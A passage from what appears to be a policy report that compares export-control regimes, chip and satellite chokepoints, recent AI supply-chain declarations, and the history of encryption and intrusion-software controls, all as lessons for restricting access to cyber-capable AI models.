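Control lists also tend to grow. An influential 1976 Pentagon report argued for controlling the know-how behind products as well as the products. Know-how is harder to divide into civilian and military kinds, so more trade came under suspicion. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to allow no exceptions for exports to the Soviet Union and pressed them to restrict even ordinary personal computers. Lind and Mastanduno argue that longer lists weaken enforcement and tempt suppliers to defect. Cyber-capable models pose the same dual-use problem from the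 start, because the model that writes exploits also drafts contracts and debugs payroll software.

### The four later regimes

CoCom was the template for later regimes, according to *Revising export control lists* (2018). Those regimes aim to stop the spread of particular weapons and do not name a rival bloc.

The main nuclear suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975, after India carried out a nuclear test in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The controls still had large gaps, and *Reforming the Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (Beck, 2000) cites Iraq's ability to buy key components for its weapons programmes. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, the NSG added a list of controlled dual-use goods and began to require that customers open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection.

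In September 2008 the NSG exempted India from that requirement, although India had conducted nuclear tests again in 1998 and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States wanted to begin civil nuclear trade with India and pressed several reluctant members until they agreed. India promised to open its civilian reactors to inspection and maintain its moratorium on tests. Supporters argued that the exemption brought a responsible nuclear power closer to the rules, while critics argued that it rewarded a country for staying outside them. The consensus rule did not protect the NSG's central condition once the group's most powerful member wanted an exception.

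The Australia Group dates from 1985, after Iraq made chemical weapons with ingredients from ordinary commercial suppliers. Its members harmonise their controls on chemicals, biological agents and related equipment. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987, covers missiles and drones that can deliver weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. It covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, and is the closest of these regimes to CoCom in subject matter.

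| Regime | Members | Decision rule | No-undercut rule | Intangible technology | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 17 at its largest | Unanimity on lists and on sensitive sales | Not needed, since one veto bound everyone | Know-how, with more emphasis from the late 1970s | Probably slowed the Soviet military; uneven enforcement |
| NSG | 48 | Consensus | Yes | Know-how tied to listed items | Tighter rules in 1992; exception for India in 2008 |
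| Australia Group | 42 countries and the EU | Consensus | Yes | Know-how tied to listed items | Closely matched national controls; still meets normally |
| MTCR | 35 | Consensus | Yes | Know-how tied to listed items | Made missile programmes slower and dearer; no plenary in 2025 |
| Wassenaar | 42 | Consensus on lists; each state decides on its own sales | No; members report some undercutting afterwards | Know-how tied to listed items, unless public | Widely copied lists; major additions blocked since 2022 |

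Russia belongs to every current regime in the table except the Australia Group, and two of the regimes it belongs to have recently deadlocked over choosing a chair. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, reports that the MTCR held no plenary in 2025 because its members could not agree on a chair. The NSG could not agree on its next plenary chair either and asked Argentina to fill in until the end of 2026. The Australia Group, by contrast, met in Sydney in July and discussed enforcement cases.

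### Why Wassenaar is weak here

When the Cold War ended, the United States wanted to replace CoCom with a wider body that included Russia and kept the veto on individual sales. Russia would stop selling arms to certain countries, and in return the West would end its technology embargo. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Transfer Restraint* reports that in July 1993 British officials praised CoCom's part in winning the Cold War but recommended closing it without a replacement, and that the Germans agreed.

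As a compromise, Wassenaar's 33 founding states kept a common list but gave up the veto on sales, so each government now decides alone whether to approve an export. Members also tell each other about some of the sales they refuse. If one of them approves a sale that another has refused, it need not tell the others until after it has granted the licence.

Changes to the list still require consensus, so Russia can veto them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. Lind and Mastanduno add that Russia has gathered intelligence from the information members share. That would be a particular problem for cyber-capable models, because members proposing a control would have to explain what the model can do and how they tested it.

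China, which publishes the strongest open-weight models, is not a member. It applied in the 2000s, but the application stalled because members had doubts about its proliferation record, and China then lost interest. According to SIPRI, China has since sponsored three UN General Assembly resolutions that criticise export controls for holding back developing countries, while giving its own controls extraterritorial reach. China belongs to the NSG and helps revise that group's lists, so it does not object to such regimes on principle.

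American support has also weakened. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) compares Wassenaar with agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and draws lessons for AI about verification, enforcement and keeping up with fast technical change. Wassenaar has no inspectors or other means of verification to make up for distrust among its members, leaves enforcement to them, and revises its lists once a year.

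The Wassenaar Arrangement has dealt with software, including encryption in 1998 and intrusion tools in 2013, but has not visibly taken up AI models. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions changes to entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Its deliberations are confidential, so members may have discussed AI without agreeing on anything. In August 2026 the head of its secretariat, György Molnár, told a conference on the arms trade that the control lists were a "public good" open to every country. His *General Debate Statement* (2026) did not mention AI. The next plenary was due in December 2026.

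### Matching national controls since 2024

When Russia vetoes a control developed at Wassenaar, the states in favour adopt it under their own laws. Britain, Canada, Japan, the United States and several EU members did this in 2024 for items such as quantum computers and advanced chip technology. Under a September 2024 rule, the United States also rewards countries that have adopted equivalent controls by letting exporters ship many of the newly controlled items to them without a licence.

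In June 2025 the EU's member states agreed that such controls should apply across the Union, and the European Commission added them to the EU's control list on 8 September. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a growing number of states are also controlling items that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement discussed but could not agree to adopt.

This is a large change in allied practice. In *COCOM's daughter?*, Wolf and Weinstein recall that when earlier American administrations asked for controls for new purposes, allies replied that their laws let them restrict little beyond what the regimes had listed, and they conclude that a new regime was necessary. Matching national controls provide a shared list and national licences, which are part of such a regime, but they do not by themselves commit a government to consult anyone before it approves a sale.

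They also rely on work that Wassenaar has already done. Its experts spent years on the technical wording for quantum computers before national governments copied it, and no comparable draft exists for AI models. Like-minded states could write one outside Wassenaar. One possible venue is Pax Silica, a grouping that the United States launched in December 2025 and that includes Japan, the Netherlands, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. However, Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel* describes its purpose as securing the supply chain for AI and semiconductors, which is a different task from deciding who may use a model.

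### A hosted model against each working part

A closed model that customers use over the internet fits some parts of this machinery badly and others better than a milling machine did.

Wassenaar's shared list controls software that is "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, and technology that is "required" for one. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI explains that a trained model could count as technology, but that the test is hard to apply to models with many uses. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking would probably not meet that test, so states would need a new entry with a threshold for cyber capability. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* notes that the process for setting the American threshold is classified, so allies could hardly copy it.

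Multilateral controls can also come too late. An entry for Mythos Preview proposed in April 2026 would normally have had to wait for the December plenary, three months after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Countries can adopt matching national controls more quickly, but the EU still took from June to September to copy controls that some of its members already had.

Before licensing access to AI models, most governments would have to decide whether their law covers remote use, which American lawyers still dispute. A state with that power could use it more flexibly than CoCom's members could use theirs. A developer can cut off a customer on the day a licence is withdrawn, whereas the Soviet Union kept its milling machines even after their sale became a scandal.

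CoCom's veto was valuable because several members made things the Soviet Union wanted. In a regime of the United States and its allies, nearly all the leading closed models would be American, so the allies would have few sales to give up and little to bargain with. They would care more about having a say in restrictions that affect them. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that allied businesses lost access to Fable and Mythos in June and had no contractual remedy. Requiring consultation before a cut-off would give allies some protection, but no earlier regime had such a rule, because all were designed to stop sales to outsiders.

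**Exchange of refusals.** Governments know which export licences they have refused, but with hosted models it is the developers who know whom they have turned away, and they have no duty to tell one another or a foreign ministry. A shared register of rejected applicants would be technically simple. But many rejected applicants are honest people with incomplete paperwork, and a mistake at one company would shut them out of every company using the register.

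Under the no-undercut rule, members consult one another before approving a sale equivalent to one that another member has refused to the same buyer. They can apply the rule to machine tools because they can compare two machines by precision and number of axes. For AI models, they would need a common test of whether a rival product is equivalent. The rule also assumes a particular buyer, but a developer that publishes its model's weights supplies everyone at once, so members could consult only about whether the weights should be published. China's proposed licensing of open-source exports could give Beijing control over that decision.

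**Enforcement.** Brockmann warns that authorities struggle to detect intangible transfers, which do not pass through customs, and may need digital forensics to prove a violation. For hosted models, the developer's servers can record every request, which is better evidence than CoCom had about a Soviet shipyard. But the records belong to a company that earns money from the customer, much as the evidence about the milling machines was held by Toshiba Machine. If the customer is an illegal reseller, the records show only the reseller's account, not the person behind it.

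## Chokepoints, and why they hold for chips better than for models

A chokepoint is a product or service with few suppliers and no ready substitute. A state that controls one can restrict a technology without first persuading forty governments to adopt a list. The United States and two allies have done this with the machines that make advanced chips. In November 2026 ten governments signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, but it contains no rules on who may use a finished model.

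### Weaponised interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how commercial networks give some states power over others. Payments, data and components tend to flow through a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hubs that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut off an opponent's access, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and can monitor what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

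Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between most of the world's banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records, a copy of which was kept in a Virginia data centre, and searched them for terrorist financing. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under an EU regulation, after American politicians had threatened to sanction the company.

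Each time a state uses a hub to cut off another country, it also shows everyone else the risk of depending on that hub. Suppose losing access would cost a country 100, and building an alternative would cost 5 a year. If the country puts the yearly chance of a cut-off at 2 per cent, its expected loss is 2 a year, so it stays. If seeing one cut-off raises its estimate to 10 per cent, its expected loss rises to 10 a year and it has reason to leave.

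Countries can take a long time to escape a chokepoint. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored its sanctions, Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel, INSTEX, to keep some trade going. European companies feared losing the American market more than they wanted Iranian customers, so INSTEX completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. A chokepoint can therefore keep working after the countries that depend on it stop supporting its use, provided a substitute is expensive or slow to build.

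### How the chip chokepoint works

A chipmaker prints circuits by shining light through a pattern onto a silicon wafer, a process called lithography. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells these machines. It spent about two decades making the technology usable in factories, and it relies on suppliers that would be just as hard to replace, such as the German firm Zeiss, which makes the mirrors.

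ASML is Dutch, but the United States has leverage over it. ASML develops its light sources in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013. American law can cover a foreign product that contains enough controlled American parts, which for sales to China normally means more than 25 per cent of the product's value. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also cover a product with no American parts if a foreign factory made it with American technology or equipment. In 2020 the United States used this rule to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, whose factories depended on American tools, from producing chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

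China has never received an EUV machine. The Dutch government let an export licence for one lapse in 2019, after American officials lobbied against the sale. China could still buy ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines, which can make fairly advanced chips if the factory exposes each layer several times.

The American controls of October 2022 on chips and chipmaking machines immediately cost American toolmakers sales, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep selling. To close this gap, the three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan then required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July, including tools for cleaning, etching and depositing material on wafers. The Netherlands did the same from September for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines and some deposition tools, and neither country's rule named China.

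The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, gave parliament three reasons for the controls: to keep Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve the country's technical lead. American leverage was probably a fourth. If the Dutch government had refused, the United States could have extended its own rules to Dutch machines. It did this for two older models in October 2023 by reducing the permitted share of American parts to zero. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models a year later. An ally in this position could keep making its own licensing decisions by adopting a matching control.

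The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe gains less from ASML's position than it could because it has no coherent semiconductor industrial policy to bargain with.

### Whether the controls slowed China

The controls have kept China from making the best chips in large numbers, but not from making good ones. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a seven-nanometre processor that the Chinese company SMIC had made without EUV machines. Making chips this way takes more steps and wastes more of them. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior American export-control official, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, a small number compared with Nvidia's output. Kessler had an interest in showing that his controls worked, but Huawei's customers also complained of shortages.

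The delay between announcing export controls and enforcing them weakened their effect. China's share of ASML's machine sales doubled from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, as Chinese factories stocked up on equipment before the Dutch licensing requirements took effect. Smuggling weakened the controls further, and so did US policy. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the controls had allowed.

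The controls also gave Beijing a strong reason to build its own machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen, with the help of former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, nine years after the Dutch licence lapsed, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

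In July 2026, *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) urged the United States to persuade its partners to help keep China from getting machines that matter to its military plans. The same month, Moonshot had to turn away subscribers to Kimi K3 because it lacked computing power. That shortage is consistent with the controls working, though a sudden success can exhaust any company's servers. Yet by late 2026, Moonshot's next model was only about three months behind the best public American one. A lead of many years in lithography had become a lead of months in models, because developers can make up for scarce chips with better training methods, distillation and computers rented abroad.

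### GPS and Galileo

Satellite navigation shows what an ally may do when it depends on a hub it does not control. The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and let civilians everywhere use it for free. Until 2000 it added errors to the civilian signal, a practice called Selective Availability, so that an enemy could not use the signal to guide weapons. Civilian receivers could be wrong by up to 100 metres, while American forces had a precise encrypted signal.

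Users found a way around the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal. A ground station at a known location can compare its true position with its GPS position and broadcast the difference, which nearby receivers use to correct their own readings. The US Coast Guard ran a network of these stations for shipping, so one part of the US government was correcting errors that another part had added. On 1 May 2000 President Clinton ordered the errors switched off. The White House said that civilian positions would become up to ten times more accurate, and that the military could now deny the signal in a specific region instead.

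Europe still went ahead with its own system, Galileo. The European Commission had proposed it in 1999, and EU ministers released the main funding in March 2002, almost two years after the GPS signal had improved. The Pentagon had lobbied against it, and in December 2001 its deputy head, Paul Wolfowitz, warned allied defence ministers in a letter that Galileo's signals could interfere with military GPS. The French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europe would become a technological "vassal" without its own system. The United States could have promised never to degrade the signal again, but Europeans would still have had to trust every later president to keep the promise. The United States did not announce until 2007 that its next satellites would lack the ability to add errors.

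Europe's independent system, Galileo, cost about €10 billion and offered its first services in December 2016, 17 years after the Commission proposed it. Until then, Europe had to rely on GPS. The United States and Europe settled their dispute over signals in 2004, and most phones now use both systems. Galileo therefore did the alliance little harm, though it ended Washington's ability to decide alone who could navigate by satellite.

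### Chips, satellites and models compared

| | EUV machines | GPS in the 1990s | Closed cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | One | One dependable civilian service | Several American developers, with Chinese open-weight models months behind |
| Time to build a substitute | About two decades for ASML; China's attempt is unfinished | 17 years for Galileo | Under five months in both cases from 2026 |
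| Ease of copying | Very hard, even with the plans | Satellites hard to copy; signal easy to correct | Weights copy like any file; distillation copies part of the ability |
| Visibility of breaches | High for machines, lower for chips | High, since corrections were public | Low for resellers and stolen weights |

The time needed to build a substitute matters most. The Netherlands can refuse a sale and expect that to matter ten years later. A government that refuses access to a model can expect the customer to find something comparable within months, often at little cost, because another developer has already paid for the training. In the earlier example, if switching cost 1 a year instead of 5, the country would want an alternative even if it put the chance of a cut-off at only 2 per cent.

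Woodward and Rogoyski recall a leaked Google memo from 2023 which claimed that AI developers had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop a rival from overtaking them. The memo was too pessimistic about the leaders in one respect, because few organisations can afford the computing power to train a leading model. The chip chokepoint therefore limits how many suppliers there can be and how many customers each can serve. But running a model takes far less hardware than training it, so chip controls come too late once the weights are public.

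Breaches of a ban on EUV machines are easy to notice. Each machine fills several cargo planes, and ASML's own engineers install and service it, so the company knows where its machines are. Smugglers have had more success with finished chips, which fit in a suitcase. Stolen model weights are even harder to trace, because the owner still has the original.

A closed model has a strong panopticon effect, because its developer can monitor its use, and a chokepoint effect, because the developer can withdraw it within hours. But using the chokepoint weakens the panopticon effect, since a customer who loses access, or fears losing it, can move to an open-weight model on its own machines, where no American company or agency can see what it does. If the United States denied access frequently, it would therefore lose a source of intelligence, and American developers would lose customers.

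### From Pax Silica to the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, aims to pool the chokepoints that different countries control. The think tank ITIF's timeline, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, lists seven signatories of its December 2025 founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers saw a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, although the State Department has always presented the initiative as more about AI than semiconductors. The initiative also has a defensive purpose, because China dominates the refining of the rare earths that chipmaking equipment needs and has restricted their export.

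Membership of Pax Silica grew quickly. By the end of its second summit, in June 2026, it had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean reports criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but he still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on 25 June, when the American export-control order still kept European customers from using Fable.

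*EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites a Euronews report that France had called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe". The European Commission replied that the declaration was a political statement without legal force.

On 15 November 2026 a smaller group went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department lists ten signatories: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Early reports differed on the number, and EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relying on the Financial Times, reported nine.

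Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives a detailed account of the text, which refers to advanced AI as "Super Intelligence". The signatories agree to protect two kinds of assets:

- Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and manufacturing capabilities essential to AI supply chains. They include technologies that would give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage if it stole or acquired them.
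- Critical infrastructure covers ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

The declaration also proposes five working groups on policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in important industries, supply-chain cooperation, secure hubs for trade and investment, and the security and resilience of AI. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of national policies against "undue access, influence or control". Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the text creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, so any concrete measure will need a later decision by the participants.

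More European signatures may follow. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), on a Chinese news portal, cites the Financial Times as expecting Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign in the week of 16 November. It adds that some EU members found Washington's proposed rules too broad and worried about their freedom to regulate. Reports from 24 and 25 November still mentioned only the original ten signatories. Dutch participation would matter most, because the declaration does not otherwise cover the country where ASML is based.

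China objected within a day, although the declaration does not name it. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed circles along ideological lines. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of politicising and "blockading" the supply chain. A political statement with no common control list falls well short of a blockade, and China had proposed its own controls on AI exports a month earlier. The complaint is more convincing as a prediction of where the initiative may lead, because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which all participate in Pax Silica, already restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

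### Why the declaration leaves out access to models

The declaration's definition of sensitive technology is broad enough to include a cyber-capable model, because the weights are software or knowledge and their theft could give a rival an intelligence advantage. The working group on AI security could take up the subject. But the reported provisions protect such technology from outsiders. They contain no threshold for dangerous capability, no criteria for approving a foreign user, and no duty to consult an ally before ending its access.

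The founding declaration came slightly closer. In the copy published by the Lithuanian government, members promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", covering the full range of AI technology. That promise would have been useful to a European bank in June, but it commits a government only to trying and lets that government decide who counts as trusted.

Supply chains are easier to agree on because each member has something the others need. Japan makes chipmaking tools and materials, South Korea makes memory chips, Australia mines critical minerals, and the Gulf states have energy and capital. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, told the Financial Times that the design of a chip, the equipment to make it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries. Every member therefore benefits from a shared promise to protect them. In an agreement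 on closed models, Washington would give up its freedom to decide who gets access, and partners without such models would have to offer something else in return, such as chipmaking tools.

Governments are also more used to enforcing controls on goods. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a related American plan, the Silicon Highway, which would begin in Panama and check sensitive cargo by comparing manifests, customs declarations and shipping records. The State Department offered up to $50 million for it in August, but by mid-November there was no public record that anyone had received the money. Such a system might catch smuggled chips, but model weights sent over the internet have no manifest to check.

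A common rule on who may use a model would also be hard to reconcile with the administration's general policy, especially for a government that keeps its own testing framework secret. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries at the June summit signed a statement favouring growth over strict AI regulation.

Six days before the San Francisco meeting, states more willing to regulate had signed a different text. In the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments, including France, Canada, Japan and Britain, joined nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. They promised common methods for evaluating advanced models, with particular attention to cyber misuse, and faster reporting of serious incidents. They also acknowledged the danger of people removing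 safeguards from open-weight models. Like the San Francisco declaration, the Paris text does not settle who may use a model. Neither the United States nor China signed it, and only Japan and Britain signed both declarations.

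## What happened when states tried to control software

Governments have twice tried to agree on who may have software that anyone can copy, first with encryption in the 1990s and then, since 2013, with tools for breaking into computers. The encryption controls delayed the spread of strong products for decades before collapsing. The controls on hacking tools survive, but their first version also covered the people who repair software.

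### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. After the Second World War, almost all users of encryption were military, and American law classed it as a munition. An exporter had to name the final customer and wait weeks or months for an individual licence. The State Department could refuse even if the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere.

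In the 1970s, academics published public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The US government sought legal power over such research but got only a voluntary scheme that let authors submit papers to the NSA for review. Diffie and Landau (2005) recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the government then turned to controlling exports, which it already had the power to do.

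Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption products by strength, which they measured by the length of the key in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In 1992 a personal computer could try every 40-bit key in about a month, and the other times in the table are calculated from that figure.

| Key length | Time for one 1992 computer to try every key | Export treatment |
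|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About a month | Quick US approval from 1992 |
| 56 bits | About 5,500 years | Conditional US approval from 1997, much freer from late 1998 |
| 64 bits | About 1.4 million years | Wassenaar's limit for uncontrolled mass-market products from December 1998 |
| 128 bits | Far longer than the age of the universe | What customers wanted by then |

A serious opponent would use more than a single personal computer to break encryption. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found a 56-bit encryption key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Two months later the US government announced looser export controls on 56-bit encryption products. Encryption strength was also a poor test of military use, because a cipher that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can protect a top-secret message equally well.

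The government also tried to preserve its own access to encrypted data. In 1993 it introduced the Clipper system, an 80-bit cipher whose keys federal agencies could obtain, but few customers wanted it. In late 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list. For two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. *Encryption*, a report on the policy by Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration, quotes Clinton's finding that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. Officials could therefore ignore foreign availability when deciding on licences.

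### Publication and the courts

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys much longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated him, but the government dropped the case. Meanwhile MIT Press had printed the program's entire source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government did not try to stop the book, although a foreign reader could turn it back into a working program.

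Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission to publish his encryption program. It told him that he needed a licence for the program, and even for the academic paper that described it. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled that the regulations violated the constitutional protection of free speech. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations. They also objected that the licensing system gave officials unlimited discretion, set no deadline once an application reached the President, and did not let applicants appeal to a court.

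The victory did not last as a precedent. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a judge dismissed what remained of the case because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. The argument would also be harder to make for AI, because the judges relied on the fact that people read source code, and nobody can read a model's weights in that way.

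### The 1998 Wassenaar compromise

Until December 1998, the Wassenaar list covered encryption of every strength but let members exempt mass-market software, whatever its key length. American officials considered this exemption a loophole. Under the compromise described in the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), members stopped controlling all products with keys of up to 56 bits and mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, but began controlling stronger mass-market products.

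The United States did not get everything it wanted. A German official quoted in IT World Canada's *Groups condemn Wassenaar crypto pact* said the other members had rejected its proposal for key recovery. He added that publicly available software remained free of restrictions and that it was absurd to call the outcome an increase in controls. Two bodies that oversee internet standards disagreed, writing in IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998) that they "deplore" the changes. The standards bodies were right about stronger products, which people would soon need, though the official was right that controls on weaker ones had not increased.

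Wassenaar leaves licensing to each member, so the compromise depended on countries as different as Denmark, which had no controls, and France, which had strict ones. Then a report to the European Parliament described how Echelon, a surveillance network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking allies, intercepted commercial communications. Many Europeans concluded that they needed encryption to protect themselves from the United States. In June 2000, 18 months after the compromise, the EU's ministers announced an end to encryption export controls among member states and close partners.

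### What ended the controls

Vice President Al Gore announced in September 1999 that the United States would relax its export controls on encryption, and the new rules followed on 14 January 2000. They largely stopped restricting products by key length. A company could submit a retail product for a single technical review and, if it heard nothing for 30 days, sell it to almost anyone. Someone posting open-source code only had to notify the government. Officials kept more control over sales to foreign governments and over equipment for large communications networks.

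Industry pressure through Congress seems to have been the immediate reason the administration loosened export controls on encryption. In 1999 a bill to free encryption exports passed all five House committees that had to consider it, and Gore wanted Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. Diffie and Landau think the administration gave way to keep the discretion that a new law would have removed. The military also had a reason to agree, because it wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with strong encryption, and companies were reluctant to build it if they could not export it.

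The availability of foreign encryption products mattered more in 2000 than it had before. A 1997 survey found 656 such products from 29 foreign countries, compared with 963 from the United States. The US government replied that American products were generally better and still dominated the market. This was a reasonable answer while other countries also had controls, but it became much weaker once the EU dropped its controls. The US matched the European rules within weeks.

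The court ruling came four months before Gore's announcement and probably added to the pressure. Publication weakened the rules more slowly, by making them hard to enforce. The Commerce Department acknowledged that proprietary encryption was easier to control than open-source code.

### How much the controls delayed

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the encryption controls failed because knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but judge that they succeeded for forty of their fifty years. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* still called the controls the most powerful obstacle to the spread of encryption.

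The licensing figures don't show the controls' main effect, which came earlier, when a company decided what to build. In the 1998 financial year the Commerce Department refused only 13 of 1,753 applications. Security works best if engineers include it from the start, and selling a strong version at home and a weak one abroad was expensive. A typical American computer company earned more than half its revenue from exports, so it often sold the weak version to everyone.

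Some of the weakness outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers demonstrated an attack they called FREAK. Many web servers still accepted the short "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, and an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

The NSA needed much less from its controls than anyone restricting cyber-capable models would, so the delay of decades is less encouraging than it sounds. The agency wanted most of the world's messages to stay readable. It lost little if a few careful people used PGP, and their encrypted messages even stood out as worth recording. Restrictions on cyber-capable models have to work against the few people most determined to get around them, so a control that stops ordinary companies but not skilled criminals would do little good, though it would have suited the NSA in 1990.

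### One definition for spyware and security tools

The second attempt began after researchers found in the early 2010s that governments were using commercial spyware against dissidents and journalists. In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added "intrusion software" to their discussions of dual-use technology and placed related tools on the control list. According to the digital-rights group Access Now, the new entry targeted products such as those of two European companies, FinFisher and Hacking Team.

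To meet the definition, software must avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or change data, or modify "the standard execution path of a program" so that the program carries out instructions from outside. This describes both spyware that takes over an activist's phone and many of the exploits that researchers write to prove that a flaw is real.

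Members controlled the products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it. They did not control the intrusion software itself, so a traveller with an infected phone would not need an export licence. Access Now blamed part of the later confusion on this separation between the definition of intrusion software and the controlled items.

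But defenders had reason for concern. A presentation by the Wassenaar Arrangement lists a malware toolkit for police and penetration-testing software as examples of controlled items. In a penetration test, a company pays someone to attack its network and find the weaknesses. The control did not cover malware samples, open-source testing tools or the reports that researchers submit for bug bounties.

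The American draft of May 2015 went further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. It counted "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as controlled technology, and the Bureau would normally have refused licences for products with zero-day exploit capabilities.

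Under the draft, an American researcher who found a flaw in a German factory controller might have needed a licence to send the manufacturer an unpublished explanation of how to exploit it. The flaw would have stayed open while the researcher waited. A security company might also have needed a licence to discuss the flaw with an Indian employee in Texas. The regulations exempt published technology, so publishing the details to everyone would have needed no licence, which could have made the most dangerous way to report a flaw the easiest.

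BIS received almost 300 comments, many raising objections of this kind. It abandoned the draft and spent 2016 and 2017 renegotiating the text with the other Wassenaar members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", as well as tools that only deliver ordinary updates. They also narrowed the entry's broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control".

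The United States adopted the revised control in 2021. *Information Security Controls* (Federal Register, 2021) sets out the rule and License Exception ACE, a general permission that allows most sales without an individual licence. The table shows how the rule applies to an American company that supplies a controlled penetration-testing tool.

| Recipient | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A bank in Germany | No |
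| A private company in China | Usually, with exceptions for some trusted firms and for defensive work |
| A Chinese government agency | Yes |
| A Chinese engineer on the company's own staff in Texas | Usually not |
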